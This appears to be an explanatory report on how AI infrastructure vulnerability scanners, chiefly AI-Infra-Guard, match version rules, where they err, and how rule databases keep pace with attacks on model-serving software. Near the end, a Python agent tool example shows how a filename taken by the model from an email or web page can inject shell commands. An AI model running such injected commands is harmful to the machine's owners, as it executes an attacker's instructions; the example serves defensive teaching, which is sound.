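The main limitation for vulnerability scanning is that Wimbauer and colleagues tested only one version of each engine. Their method might reveal that a hidden server runs vLLM, but there is no evidence yet that it could distinguish version 0.14.0 from 0.14.1, which fixed CVE-2026-22778.

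## How does a scanner decide whether the software is vulnerable?

After a scanner identifies a program and tries to read its version, it checks the vulnerability rules for that program. Most of these rules give a range of affected versions, and if the server's version falls in that range, the scanner reports the flaw.

AI-Infra-Guard looks up rules by the program's name, which must match exactly, including capital letters. NewReleases' *AI-Infra-Guard v4.5.0* (2026), a copy of the project's release notes, lists July corrections to rules whose names differed from those in the fingerprints. The developers also removed four rules that had no matching fingerprint. A rule with either problem never produces a finding, however old the server is.

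### Version predicates and the order of versions

Rule writers can usually take the predicate from an advisory. AI-Infra-Guard expresses the range in the same small language as its fingerprints, with `version` as the field and four extra operators: `<`, `<=`, `>` and `>=`. A rule for the Ollama memory leak CVE-2026-7482, which version 0.17.1 fixes, could use this predicate:

`version < "0.17.1"`

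The SQL injection in LiteLLM first appeared in version 1.81.16, so its predicate also needs a lower bound:

`version >= "1.81.16" && version < "1.83.7"`

These comparisons require a total order. For any two different versions, one must come before the other, and if A comes before B and B before C, then A must come before C. Ordinary version numbers meet this requirement because a program can compare the first numbers, then the second if those are equal, and then the third. For example, version 1.83.7 is later than 1.81.16 because the first numbers are equal and 83 is greater than 81.

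Matching versions is harder when projects number their releases differently, a problem that predates today's AI software. GitLab (2021) wrote that different dialects of semantic versioning, the usual three-number convention, had kept it from building general tools to match versions in its advisory database. It also could not realistically check entries by hand, because its sources held hundreds of thousands of them.

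Some advisories, such as the official record for SGLang's CVE-2026-5760, identify the affected software only by a commit, which is a saved state of the source code. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-21869 (GCVE-0-2026-21869)* (2026) describes the affected copies of llama.cpp as "commits 55d4206c8 and prior". A rule writer has to look up the commit in the project's history and work out which numbered builds contain it.

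A missing version number can also mislead rule writers. The Ollama flaw CVE-2024-8063 affects versions up to 0.3.3, but the project's records list no fixed version. A rule writer might conclude that nobody has fixed the flaw and leave out the upper bound, and the rule would then flag every later Ollama server. Chainguard's *CGA-v5fv-xc43-vp33* explains that the records list no fix because later releases are not affected.

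According to NewReleases' *AI-Infra-Guard v4.6.0* (2026), the developers fixed a bug in August that let a malformed version rule, such as one with a typing mistake, crash the program's parser.

### How AI-Infra-Guard normalizes versions

AI-Infra-Guard rewrites irregular versions before comparing them, a step called version normalization. Yang and colleagues give these examples:

| Version found | Rewritten as | What the program does |
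|---|---|---|
| v1.2.3 | 1.2.3 | Removes the leading "v" |
| latest | The highest possible version | Assumes that the software is up to date |
| 2.3.dev | 2.3.0 | Replaces the part made of letters with 0 |
| 1.0.0rc1 | 1.0.0 | Removes the release-candidate ending |
| b7824 | 7824 | Removes the leading letter |
| (empty) | 0 | Assumes the lowest possible version |

The result always has a place in the order, but not always the right one.

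AI-Infra-Guard can miss flaws in release candidates, which are nearly finished versions that developers publish for testing. Suppose developers fix a flaw after 1.0.0rc1 and before 1.0.0, and the predicate is `version < "1.0.0"`. AI-Infra-Guard turns 1.0.0rc1 into 1.0.0, which is not below 1.0.0, and reports nothing. This is a false negative, because the release candidate still has the flaw. The scanner can miss flaws in a development snapshot such as 2.3.dev in the same way, since developers usually produce it before they release 2.3.0.

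Semantic versioning places a release candidate before the final release, so a scanner that followed it would report the flaw in 1.0.0rc1. That would be correct in this example but wrong if the developers had already included the fix in the release candidate. A scanner can't distinguish the two cases from the version alone. Reporting the flaw seems the better choice, because checking a test build unnecessarily does less harm than missing a vulnerable one.

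This matters for vLLM's nightly builds, which contain the project's newest unfinished code. Tencent tells users to scan a nightly build by starting it and giving AI-Infra-Guard its address, and says the scanner will detect the version automatically. But if a build reports itself as 0.14.1.dev, normalization turns that into 0.14.1, the release that fixed the video flaw CVE-2026-22778, so the scanner can treat the build as fixed even if it is older than the fix.

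Developers can also fix a flaw without immediately changing the version number. On 11 May 2026, Ollama's developers added a fix for two flaws in its Windows updater to their main code. Hartmann (2026) reported in *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week* that no numbered release contained it yet. Anyone who built Ollama from the main code would therefore have had a fix that the newest release lacked. A rule that checks only the version number would also flag Linux machines, which these flaws don't affect.

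Docker users often download a program under the label "latest". The label doesn't update the copy on their machine, so an Ollama image from 2025 can still carry it. If AI-Infra-Guard receives "latest" as the version, it assumes the highest possible one. No rule with an upper bound, such as "below 0.17.1", will then match the old image, even if it is vulnerable. This may be uncommon in remote scans, because many programs report their actual version number over the network, whatever label their image has.

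**Empty versions.** The scanner treats an empty version as zero, so an empty version matches every rule that has only an upper bound, including the Ollama rule above. It doesn't match the LiteLLM rule, because zero is below that rule's lower bound of 1.81.16. Whether the scanner reports a flaw then depends on how long the flaw has existed, not on anything about the server.

A label without digits, such as "nightly", would presumably also become zero. In that case AI-Infra-Guard would treat "latest" as the newest possible version and "nightly" as the oldest, although a nightly build is often newer than the latest release. A scanner could avoid both errors by returning "unknown" for such labels instead of ranking them.

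When several replies each limit what a server's version could be, AI-Infra-Guard combines those limits into the narrowest range that fits them all. For example, one reply might include a feature that first appeared in 1.2, while another lacks a field added in 1.5. The version must then be at least 1.2 and below 1.5, so the server can't have a flaw fixed in 1.1 but may have one fixed in 1.4. If the limits contradict each other, the procedure reports failure. This could happen when a proxy distributes requests among servers running different versions.

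### Testing three builds of llama.cpp

llama.cpp can split a model across several machines. Each helper machine runs an optional program called the RPC server (RPC stands for remote procedure call), which does calculations for another machine. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, describes CVE-2026-137567, a flaw in this program with a severity score of 9.8. The RPC server skips a memory check in one special case, so anyone who can reach it can make it write outside the intended memory. This can crash the program or let the attacker run code.

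The flaw affects builds b11450 to b12657. The developers released the fixed build, b12658, on 24 November 2026, two days before the security company VulnCheck disclosed the flaw. The predicate is therefore:

`version >= "b11450" && version < "b12658"`

Two other llama.cpp flaws are useful for comparison. NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* records an earlier flaw in the RPC code that affects every build before b8492. Faisal also mentions CVE-2026-137057, which lets a caller hang llama.cpp's web server and exhaust its memory. Three builds give these results:

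| Build | CVE-2026-137567 (b11450 to b12657) | CVE-2026-34159 (before b8492) | CVE-2026-137057 (b7118 onwards, fixed in b12604) |
|---|---|---|---|
| b7824 | No match, because 7824 is below 11450 | Match | Match |
| b12604 | Match | No match | No match if the predicate uses `<`, but a match if it uses `<=` |
| b12658 | No match | No match | No match |

An operator who updated from b7824 to b12604 would have escaped the two older problems but acquired the newest one.

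Faisal gives the affected range as "b7118 to b12604" but also names b12604 as the fix, so whether a scanner flags b12604 depends on how its rule compares versions. A rule writer should use `<` with the first fixed build so that the scanner doesn't flag servers already updated to that build.

Removing the "b" works well for llama.cpp because its build numbers always increase. A scanner that compared the labels as text would place "b12658" before "b8492", because the character 1 comes before 8. It would then wrongly report CVE-2026-34159 on b12658, which is more than 4,000 builds after the fix.

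### Is the vulnerable part running?

A match for CVE-2026-137567 shows that a copy of llama.cpp is in the affected range, but not that the RPC server is running. Faisal calls the RPC server a niche feature and says the flaw doesn't affect a machine that has never started it. If a company has 200 llama.cpp servers in the affected range and 10 run the RPC server, a rule that checks only the version will produce 10 correct reports and 190 false positives. Its precision is 5%, even though it compared every build number correctly.

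The rule can also miss vulnerable machines. In a typical split installation, one machine runs llama.cpp's web server and the helper machines run only the RPC server. AI-Infra-Guard's fingerprints rely on web pages, so they can identify the first machine but may not identify the helpers. The scanner could then report the first machine, which doesn't have the flaw, and miss the vulnerable helpers.

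A scanner could improve on this by checking port 50052, where the RPC server normally listens. An open port would make the finding more credible, although another program could be using it. An open port would also be worth investigating whatever the build, because the RPC server has no login, and llama.cpp's documentation calls it "fragile and insecure" and warns against running it on an open network. Faisal counts three critical flaws in it within about five weeks.

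Other llama.cpp flaws have preconditions that a remote scanner can't check. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43630* (2026) describes a memory leak in builds b5702 to b7653 that an attacker can exploit only if they can already write to the folder where llama.cpp saves its state. The scanner can read the build number but not the folder's permissions.

Scanners with access to source code can sometimes check for evidence that a project uses the vulnerable part of the software, as well as checking the version. Semgrep's *r2c-internal-project-depends-on* gives an example rule for an old version of Amazon's command-line tool. The rule reports the flaw only if the project also uses the module that contains it.

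### Verified, version-based and inferred findings

Yang and colleagues divide AI-Infra-Guard's findings into three kinds according to their evidence.

A **verified finding** means the scanner observed the exposure directly. In April 2026 the project added rules that look for agent configuration files on the web, at 13 locations according to Tencent. The scanner requests an MCP settings file and reports it only if the reply is valid JSON. For an .env file, which often holds passwords and keys, the reply must contain a line that sets a credential to a random-looking value. NewReleases' *AI-Infra-Guard v4.1.6* (2026) notes that the developers changed the .env test, then went back to matching API key patterns.

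The .env test is stronger than the JSON test. If a site answers requests for missing pages with a success code and a JSON error message, a scanner that checks only for valid JSON will report the message as a settings file. Rule writers could prevent this by also requiring a field name that belongs in an MCP settings file. Even the .env test can't show whether a leaked key still works, and a decoy server can return a fake one.

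A **version-based finding** means that the version the scanner read falls in an affected range. For example, *Ollama < 0.1.34 Multiples Vulnerabilities* (2025), a check in Tenable's scanner, reports several flaws if an Ollama server gives a version below 0.1.34. According to its description, the scanner has not tested for the flaws and relies only on the version number that the program reports.

An **inferred finding** is based only on the program's identity. AI-Infra-Guard produces one when a rule has no version predicate. Some of these rules cover flaws with no public demonstration, and others cover flaws that affect every version. For example, Microsoft had not fixed the flaw in Sarathi-Serve when Oligo Security published ShadowMQ, so a rule for it would have needed no version predicate. Once the developers release a fix, such a rule wrongly flags fixed versions unless somebody adds a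 predicate.

In June 2026, AI-Infra-Guard had 1,443 vulnerability rules, and it has since passed 2,000. Of the rules it had in June, 1,356 (94%) had a version predicate and 87 (6%) had none. Yang and colleagues label all 87 as inferred and don't count the verified rules separately. Some of the 87 may produce verified findings, because a rule that retrieves an exposed file doesn't need a version either.

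The paper also says that when a scanner can identify a program without logging in, that often means the program is open to strangers. This is reasonable when the scanner recognises Ollama from its list of models, which strangers shouldn't be able to read. But it doesn't follow when the scanner recognises Dify from its page title, because a program can show its title on the login page.

### Does rule matching have near-zero false positives?

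Yang and colleagues claim "near-zero false positives", which could mean that the program rarely makes a mistake in matching text or comparing numbers. That is plausible for regular versions, since the same inputs always give the same result. But users want to know how often a reported flaw is really there. The paper's chapter on infrastructure scanning gives no measured false-positive rate, and it describes the rule counts as a measure of "scope, not effectiveness".

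The claim is hardest to defend when the scanner can't read the version. Yang and colleagues give two accounts of this case that don't fully agree. They first say that GetAdvisories, the function that selects the rules to report, accepts a rule only if the version is known and satisfies the rule's predicate, or if the rule has no predicate. By that account, a rule with a predicate should produce nothing when the version is unknown. They later say that the engine accepts a rule based on the program's identity alone if it can't extract a version.

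The normalization table suggests another possibility, since it turns an empty version into zero. The three behaviours would give different results for a server with an unreadable version:

| Rule | Skip rules that have a predicate | Treat the version as 0 | Accept every rule for the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama, below 0.17.1 | Not reported | Reported | Reported |
| LiteLLM, from 1.81.16 to below 1.83.7 | Not reported | Not reported | Reported |
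| Any rule without a predicate | Reported | Reported | Reported |

The last column is the most likely, because the two descriptions could refer to the same code. The function may compare versions when it has both a version and a predicate, and accept the rule otherwise. It would then accept the rule when either is missing, although the first description mentions only a missing predicate. This also fits the paper's stated preference for coverage.

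The wording is inconclusive, but an operator can test the scanner release they use by setting up fully updated copies of Ollama and LiteLLM, blocking requests for the version, and scanning both. If the scanner reports the LiteLLM flaw in the table, it accepts rules without checking the version. If it reports only the Ollama flaw, it treats the version as zero. If it reports neither, it skips rules that have a predicate.

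NewReleases' *AI-Infra-Guard v4.1.15* (2026) reports that the database held 655 OpenClaw vulnerabilities in late June. If the engine does accept every rule, a scan of a fully updated OpenClaw server that hides its version could therefore produce about 655 findings, nearly all of them false. The number of inferred findings would also depend little on the 87 rules without a predicate, because any rule would produce an inferred finding when the scanner doesn't know the version.

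A scanner can miss a version because of its own flaws. NewReleases' *AI-Infra-Guard v4.1.10* (2026) lists two fixes from May, one that improved version detection for Dify and one that corrected the SGLang fingerprint, which had its version section in the wrong place. Before that correction, AI-Infra-Guard may have been unable to read the version even when an SGLang server reported it.

False positives can also distort the security score. AI-Infra-Guard starts from a full score and deducts points for each finding according to its severity. Yang and colleagues don't mention any adjustment for weak evidence. Without one, an updated server that hides its version could score worse than an outdated server that reveals it.

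The claim of near-zero false positives is therefore most credible for verified findings with a specific test, such as the one for .env files. For version-based findings, its accuracy depends on how many servers running affected versions also meet the flaw's other conditions. The claim is probably wrong for inferred findings on servers whose version the scanner can't read.

### How to weigh each kind of finding

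According to the paper, AI-Infra-Guard ranks its findings by confidence, but the paper's list of what a scan returns doesn't include a confidence level for each advisory. A reader can often work it out. If the report shows no version next to a program's name, any advisory listed for that program is inferred unless it comes with evidence, such as the contents of an exposed file.

A verified finding justifies immediate action. If the scanner has retrieved a file containing keys, the owner should remove the file and replace the keys without waiting to learn whether anyone else has found them. A quick look at the server's reply is enough to rule out an error message or a decoy.

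A version-based finding is a good reason to update, especially if strangers can reach the server. Updating is often quicker than proving that the flaw can't be exploited. If an update would interrupt important work, the operator should first check what the rule doesn't, such as whether the RPC server is running or whether a supplier has fixed the flaw without changing the version number.

An inferred finding usually calls for checking the software's version first. The owner can log in to the machine, read the version, and compare it with the advisory, which may settle hundreds of reports at once. If the flaw affects every version, identifying the program is enough, and the finding is about as strong as a version-based one.

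Researchers who scan other people's servers can't log in to check inferred findings, so they should count these separately, or leave them out, when they estimate how many servers are vulnerable.

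## How is a rule database built, and can it keep up with attackers?

Someone has to write each vulnerability rule, usually from an advisory. Attackers can read the same advisory, so a rule helps most if it reaches operators before the first attack. CVE-2026-33626, a flaw in the serving engine LMDeploy, left very little time to get a rule to operators.

The flaw is a server-side request forgery with a severity score of 7.5. According to the maintainers' advisory, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), the image-loading function fetched any address a caller sent without checking whether it was internal. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) lists 0.12.3 as the fixed version and reports the first known attack, which targeted a decoy the company had set up after reading the advisory.

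### Where rule writers learn about a flaw

News of the LMDeploy flaw spread in stages, which Sysdig recorded:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 April, 15:09 | The maintainers publish an advisory in LMDeploy's own GitHub repository |
| 20 April, 21:16 | The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) creates an entry |
| 21 April, 15:04 | GitHub publishes the advisory in its main database |
| 22 April, 03:35 | An attacker tries the flaw on Sysdig's decoy |

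A rule writer who watched LMDeploy's repository would have had three more days to write a rule than one who watched GitHub's main database. Sysdig says there is no easy way to search advisories in individual repositories, so a team has to monitor each project separately. That is impractical for a scanner that covers all kinds of software, but feasible for one that covers about a hundred AI programs.

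Advisories in GitHub's main database also vary in quality. In *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined all 288,604 advisories in it as of August 2025. GitHub had reviewed 23,563 of them, or 8%. A reviewer confirms that an advisory is valid and links it to a specific software package so that automated tools can use it. Many of the other 92% concern software that GitHub's package lists don't cover, so they aren't waiting for a review. The researchers found that GitHub reviews advisories faster when they start in a project's own repository than when they come from the NVD. The LMDeploy advisory started in the project's repository and still took almost three days to reach the main database.

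Some flaws never reach the NVD. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (2025) describes CVE-2021-3902, which stayed reserved with no explanation in its record, so the NVD had no entry for it. Such gaps can spread to other databases, since 99.3% of the GitHub advisories in the study referred to the NVD.

The NVD has also become less useful for flaws that it does list, since NIST cut back on adding details in April 2026. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) lists the three groups of records that still have priority:

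- flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV);
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses;
- flaws in "critical software", which a US executive order defines by category, such as operating systems, web browsers, container environments and remote-access tools.

Model serving engines are not among the categories. The LMDeploy flaw was not in the KEV catalogue when Sysdig wrote its report, so it would probably have qualified only if a federal agency used LMDeploy. The LiteLLM flaws that CISA listed do qualify, but only because someone had already exploited them. NIST concedes that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws and accepts requests by email to analyse them. It also no longer re-analyses every record that changes, so its data can stay out of date after a maintainer corrects the range of affected versions.

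Rule writers for AI software therefore do best to start with the maintainers' advisory and check it against the NVD and other databases.

### How reliable are the published version ranges?

An advisory that is published quickly can still list the wrong versions. The official record for one SGLang flaw first gave the affected version as "0.59", and a notice about Ollama's memory leak listed the fixed version as affected. *VDB Woes* (2026), a Rants of Deranged Squirrel blog series on vulnerability databases, lists slow updates, conflicting information and missing vulnerabilities as the most common complaints about these databases. It also criticises their lack of quality assurance.

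Measuring how often the ranges are wrong is difficult because it requires a more reliable source to compare them with. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (2026) tested scanners against a list of software versions and their known flaws. To build the list, the researchers picked specific package versions and looked up their flaws in the OSV database, which matched each version against its published ranges. This is a sensible way to compare scanners, but it can't reveal errors in the ranges. If OSV wrongly lists a version as affected, the test counts a scanner that repeats the error as correct and gives a false negative to one that avoids it.

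An independent test would involve installing the versions on either side of each boundary and checking whether each one has the flaw. That takes far more work than querying a database, but a rule writer can do it for one flaw at a time.

US agencies are trying to improve vulnerability data. In *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, Poireault (2026) reported in August that NIST wanted advice on adapting its database to AI-powered research. In September, CISA published a framework for better CVE data. In *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, Mascellino (2026) links the framework to the rising number of flaws.

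### Writing and testing the LMDeploy rule

A version rule for the LMDeploy flaw needs little more than the program's name and the first fixed version. In simplified form, it could look like this:

```
program:   lmdeploy
flaw:      CVE-2026-33626
severity:  high
affected:  version < "0.12.3"
advice:    Update to 0.12.3 or later. Until then, turn off
           image input or remove image addresses at a proxy.
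```

Sysdig treats every version up to 0.12.2 as affected, so the rule has no lower bound. This may be slightly too broad, because versions released before LMDeploy accepted images can't have the flaw. The rule also flags servers whose operators have turned off image input, so the advice mentions this.

The alternative is an active check, which tests the server's behaviour. A conclusive check would have to make the server request an address inside the owner's network, because even a patched server would presumably still fetch an image from a public test site. That request could reach a real database, so a version check is safer here, though its evidence is weaker. For an exposed settings file, an active check is better because requesting the file is harmless.

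Before releasing the rule, its author should run it against a vulnerable copy and a fixed one. A few simulated replies can catch other mistakes:

| Version the server reports | Correct result | Mistake that this test catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12.2 (real copy) | Match | An upper bound that is too low |
| 0.12.3 (real copy) | No match | `<=` where the rule needs `<` |
| 0.9.0 (simulated) | Match | Comparing versions as text, which puts 0.9.0 after 0.12.3 |
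| None (simulated) | "Version unknown" | Reporting a flaw without evidence of the version |

Active checks need more testing. VulnCheck writes an exploit, runs it on targets its staff built, creates a detection from the result and then tries to evade it. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) explains that the team also reviews other people's exploit code, and had examined more than 17,800 examples and write-ups by mid-August. AI-generated fakes are now common for prominent flaws, and the most common reason for rejecting a GitHub repository is that it contains no exploit code. A rule based on a fake would look for behaviour unrelated to the flaw, and only a test on a vulnerable copy of the software would expose the mistake.

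Anyone can propose a rule for AI-Infra-Guard by adding a text file to the project's vulnerability folder and submitting the change on GitHub. The contribution guide in *AI Infra Guard* includes an instruction to follow the format of existing rules, but none to test a rule on vulnerable and fixed copies of the software. The maintainers would therefore have to catch a wrong boundary between the two when they review the submission.

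### Can language models write the rules?

The most detailed evidence comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose security staff could not write rules fast enough by hand. In 2025 the NVD published over 15 times as many high-severity flaws as one internal team could cover. *RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes the rules instead. These rules recognise attacks in web traffic rather than identifying vulnerable servers, but writing them poses similar problems.

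RuleForge downloads public templates for the Nuclei scanner once a week and ranks the flaws they cover, with extra weight for those that attackers are known to exploit. For each flaw it chooses, the model writes five candidate rules and can revise each one up to five times. The candidates then go through several checks:

1. The model invents seven malicious requests and three harmless ones, and the rule must classify at least eight of the ten correctly.
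2. A second prompt asks a model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, how likely the rule is to miss attacks and how likely it is to detect something merely associated with the flaw.
3. The system runs the rule on a sample of up to five billion real requests. If the rule matches requests from 10 to 500 internet addresses, more than 70% of those addresses must have a record of malicious activity.
4. A security engineer reviews the rule.

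The first check is lenient towards false positives. A rule that catches all seven attacks but also flags two of the three harmless requests scores eight out of ten and passes. The researchers allow two errors because the model sometimes labels its own test requests wrongly.

In a test on 50 flaws, adding the second check did not change the number of correct rules generated. It reduced false positives by 67% and the number of rules that matched no traffic by 71%.

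Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a moderately good judge of rules. In a separate test on 100 rules, it scored a good rule above a bad one 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its reasoning agreed with an expert's on six of nine rules, and it was overconfident on the other three, but nine rules are too few to rule out chance. The model dates from early 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

For these results, the researchers counted a rule as correct if it passed the third check, which is only a proxy for correctness. The check works only for flaws that attackers are already trying to exploit, so a correct rule for a flaw that nobody has attacked yet would match no traffic and fail. RuleForge also can't start until somebody has written a Nuclei template, which happens for only some flaws.

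Version rules should be easier for a model to write. The model only has to extract a program name and a version range from the advisory, and a script can run the boundary tests. The main danger is that the advisory is wrong, which a model working from the text alone may not notice. Tencent appears to have automated part of this work already, because *AI Infra Guard* credits Xing Zheng, the head of Tencent's Zhuque Lab, with proposing an automated mechanism for updating rules.

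### What the growth of AI-Infra-Guard's database measures

Tencent released AI-Infra-Guard in early 2025, and its database grew quickly in 2026:

| Date in 2026 | AI components | Vulnerability rules |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April | 55 | Not stated |
| 14 May | 64 | Not stated |
| 28 May | 68 | Over 600 added |
| June, in the paper by Yang and colleagues | Over 75 | 1,443 |
| June, in the project's documentation | Over 100 | Over 1,600 |
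| July, version 4.5.0 | 130 | 1,888 |

The two June figures for components probably count different things. The developers added 39 fingerprints on 8 June. With the 68 components from May, that makes 107, the number of fingerprint rules that Yang and colleagues report. The documentation may therefore count every program that AI-Infra-Guard can recognise, while the paper may count only those with vulnerability rules. Recognising a program helps with an inventory but not with finding the program's flaws.

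The number of rules is a poor measure of detection, partly because many of them concern a single program, OpenClaw. The developers added 281 OpenClaw entries in one release on 23 March, and by late June the database held 655 OpenClaw vulnerabilities. If each has one rule, OpenClaw rules made up between 35% and 41% of all rules at the time. These rules don't help a company that doesn't use OpenClaw.

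Some rules also add nothing for anyone. The developers removed duplicates in May, which lowered the count without making the scanner worse. The rules with a wrong program name could never match, but they also counted towards the total until the developers corrected them.

A better measure would be the scanner's precision and recall on a test set, which a company could build from the five or ten AI programs it uses.

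### More than 100,000 vulnerabilities in a year

VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 on 13 November. CVE.ICU counted 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge to people searching for flaws with AI. In June, Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* reported an estimate for the year. The actual total had passed it by a wide margin with seven weeks left.

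VulnCheck's total averages about 316 new CVEs a day. In 2025, its most productive year, NIST added details to nearly 42,000 records, or about 115 a day. At that rate, it could process only slightly more than a third of new CVEs.

AI-Infra-Guard's coverage depends on how many of the published flaws in the programs it scans have a rule. Its 1,888 rules equal about 2% of the year's CVEs, but that percentage doesn't measure coverage, because most CVEs concern software it doesn't try to scan and many of its rules cover flaws from earlier years.

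Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that CVEs rose 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's KEV catalogue rose 37%. In October, Microsoft released 1,415 advisories, and attackers had exploited one of the flaws. VulnCheck keeps a larger list of exploited flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 495 additions to that list in the first half of 2026, 28 of them in AI systems.

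Twenty-eight flaws in six months is about one a week, which even a small team could handle. But the team can't know in advance which flaws attackers will choose, and it can't rely on CISA's catalogue to find out. VulnCheck saw attackers exploit two Langflow flaws, CVE-2026-0769 and CVE-2026-5027, that CISA had not listed. Across all software, only 12 of the 61 newly exploited flaws that VulnCheck observed on its own test machines were in the catalogue.

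### Twelve and a half hours

The attack on Sysdig's LMDeploy decoy came 12 hours and 31 minutes after GitHub published the advisory in its main database. Over eight minutes, the attacker used the image loader to look for cloud credentials and databases on the internal network, and tried one of LMDeploy's administrative functions. Sysdig found no public exploit code at the time. The advisory named the vulnerable file and the missing check, which Sysdig considers enough for an attacker, or a language model, to work out how to exploit the flaw.

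LMDeploy is also not an obvious target. It had 7,798 GitHub stars, about a tenth as many as vLLM or Ollama, so operators of less popular programs can't assume that attackers will ignore them.

How far a rule database could have kept up depends on how often it updates and which source its authors watch. Suppose they write a rule the moment they see the advisory, and the advisory appears at a random point between two scheduled updates. The chance that the rule reaches users before the attack is then the time available divided by the time between updates:

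| Source the authors watch | Time until the attack | Daily updates | Weekly updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's main database | 12 h 31 min | 52% | 7% |
| NVD | 30 h 19 min | 100% | 18% |
| LMDeploy's repository | 84 h 26 min | 100% | 50% |

These chances are optimistic because they leave out the time needed to write and test a rule. If that took six hours, the 52% chance would fall to 27%. Operators must then download the rule, run a scan and update LMDeploy before they are safe. In this case, watching the right source would have helped as much as publishing rules more often.

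AI-Infra-Guard was much slower. Its release notes first list LMDeploy as a covered program on 14 May, 22 days after the attack. Between March and June the project published a new version about once a week, though not every version added rules. Since 23 April, users have also been able to start a vulnerability database update themselves.

The interval of 12 hours and 31 minutes comes from one company's decoys, so someone may have attacked a different server earlier. It is also weak evidence about the typical flaw. Garrity found that the median time from a CVE's publication to its addition to VulnCheck's list was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. For at least half of the exploited flaws, then, even weekly updates would leave operators plenty of time.

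For other flaws, no update schedule is fast enough. Attackers exploited 23.43% of the flaws on VulnCheck's list, or about 116 of the 495, on or before the day the CVE appeared. These figures depend on publication dates, which are not always accurate. *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records* (Gooding, 2026) attributes the problem to an old system that MITRE plans to retire in 2027. An error of a few hours hardly affects a median of 80 days, but it could change whether an attack seems to come before or after publication.

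A team that keeps an inventory of its AI software knows where it runs LMDeploy and can update those servers when the advisory appears, without waiting for a rule. Restricting the servers' outgoing connections would also have limited this attack, even before anyone knew about the flaw.

### Should detection rules be public?

Attackers can use public rules to find vulnerable servers. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 sessions against decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026 and identified two separate campaigns.

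In one campaign, someone tried to make servers contact outside addresses, partly through Ollama's function for downloading models. The requests came from 62 IP addresses in 27 countries, but 99% had the same technical signature, which suggested a shared tool, probably Nuclei. GreyNoise believes security researchers or bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, were responsible. It adds that the campaign's scale, 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas, went beyond ordinary research.

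The other campaign accounted for 80,469 sessions, or 88% of the total, so at most 10,934 came from the campaign that probably used Nuclei. In the larger campaign, two addresses tried more than 73 AI models over eleven days with harmless questions, such as how many states the United States has. GreyNoise thinks the aim was to find badly configured proxies that would give free access to commercial models. It attributes this campaign to professional attackers because both addresses had a history of exploiting other flaws. Keeping vulnerability rules secret would not have prevented this campaign, the more worrying of the two, because it needed only ordinary questions.

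Publishing rules lets many more defenders use and check them. Through AI-Infra-Guard's contribution system, for example, anyone who notices a wrong version range can correct it. Other defensive tools can also build on public rules, as RuleForge does by turning Nuclei templates into rules that detect attacks. Keeping rules secret would not have protected LMDeploy, since the attacker needed only the advisory.

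The case against publishing rules is strongest for active checks. A template that tests for a flaw may contain most of what an attacker needs to exploit it, in a form that works on thousands of servers at once. Because so much exploit code is fake, a tested template is more valuable to attackers, who can trust it to work. The time a template saves them also matters more if attackers are getting faster. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to turn patches and advisories into working attacks.

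Rule authors should publish a version rule immediately, because it contains almost nothing that the advisory doesn't. An active check can do more harm, especially in the first days, when few operators have updated. Rule authors could publish a version rule first and the active check later, or limit the check to looking for a harmless sign of the flaw. But until the active check is released, operators who can't read a server's version have no way to test it remotely. Once attackers are exploiting a flaw widely, there is little reason to withhold the check.

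## What can rules find by reading source code and configuration files?

A scanner that reads source code can look for the mistake itself before anyone starts the program. It can therefore find flaws that have no CVE number, including those in tools that a company wrote for its own agents, whereas a version rule can find only flaws that somebody has already reported.

But the scanner needs access to the files. Anyone can download the code of an open-source serving engine, but usually only a company itself can scan its private tools and settings. Source code also reveals little about how a program is deployed. Yang and colleagues point out that reading it can't, in general, prove that a server is open to strangers. That depends on the firewall, the proxy and the address the operator chose.

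### Text patterns, syntax trees and taint analysis

Suppose a developer gives an agent this tool for counting the lines in a report:

```python
@tool
def count_lines(filename: str) -> str:
    """Count the lines in a report."""
    command = "wc -l reports/" + filename
    return subprocess.check_output(command, shell=True, text=True)
```

The `@tool` line makes the function available to the agent, and the model chooses the filename. The function puts that name into a command and passes the command to a shell. Some characters in a filename can make the shell start a second command, so anyone who influences the name may be able to run commands on the machine. The model may have taken the name from an email or a web page. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) describes language models as a possible new source of untrusted input for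 familiar kinds of flaw. The developer can fix the tool by starting `wc` without a shell, passing the path as a separate argument, and checking that the path stays inside the reports folder.

A text pattern could find this flaw by searching for the characters `shell=True`. Such rules are fast and easy to write, but they also match a comment that warns against using `shell=True`.

A syntax-tree pattern avoids that error. The scanner parses the code into a tree of functions, calls and arguments, and the rule matches any call to `check_output` whose `shell` argument is true. Comments and spacing don't affect the match, but the rule still reports a harmless call that always runs the same command.

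Taint analysis traces untrusted input from where it enters the code (the source) to a dangerous operation (the sink). In the example, the source is `filename`, which flows into `command` and reaches the sink, `check_output`. A taint rule can also list sanitizers, which make input safe. One sanitizer, Python's `shlex.quote()`, makes the shell treat text as a single argument.

These are the results that simple versions of each rule would give for command injection:

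| Code | Text pattern | Syntax-tree pattern | Taint analysis |
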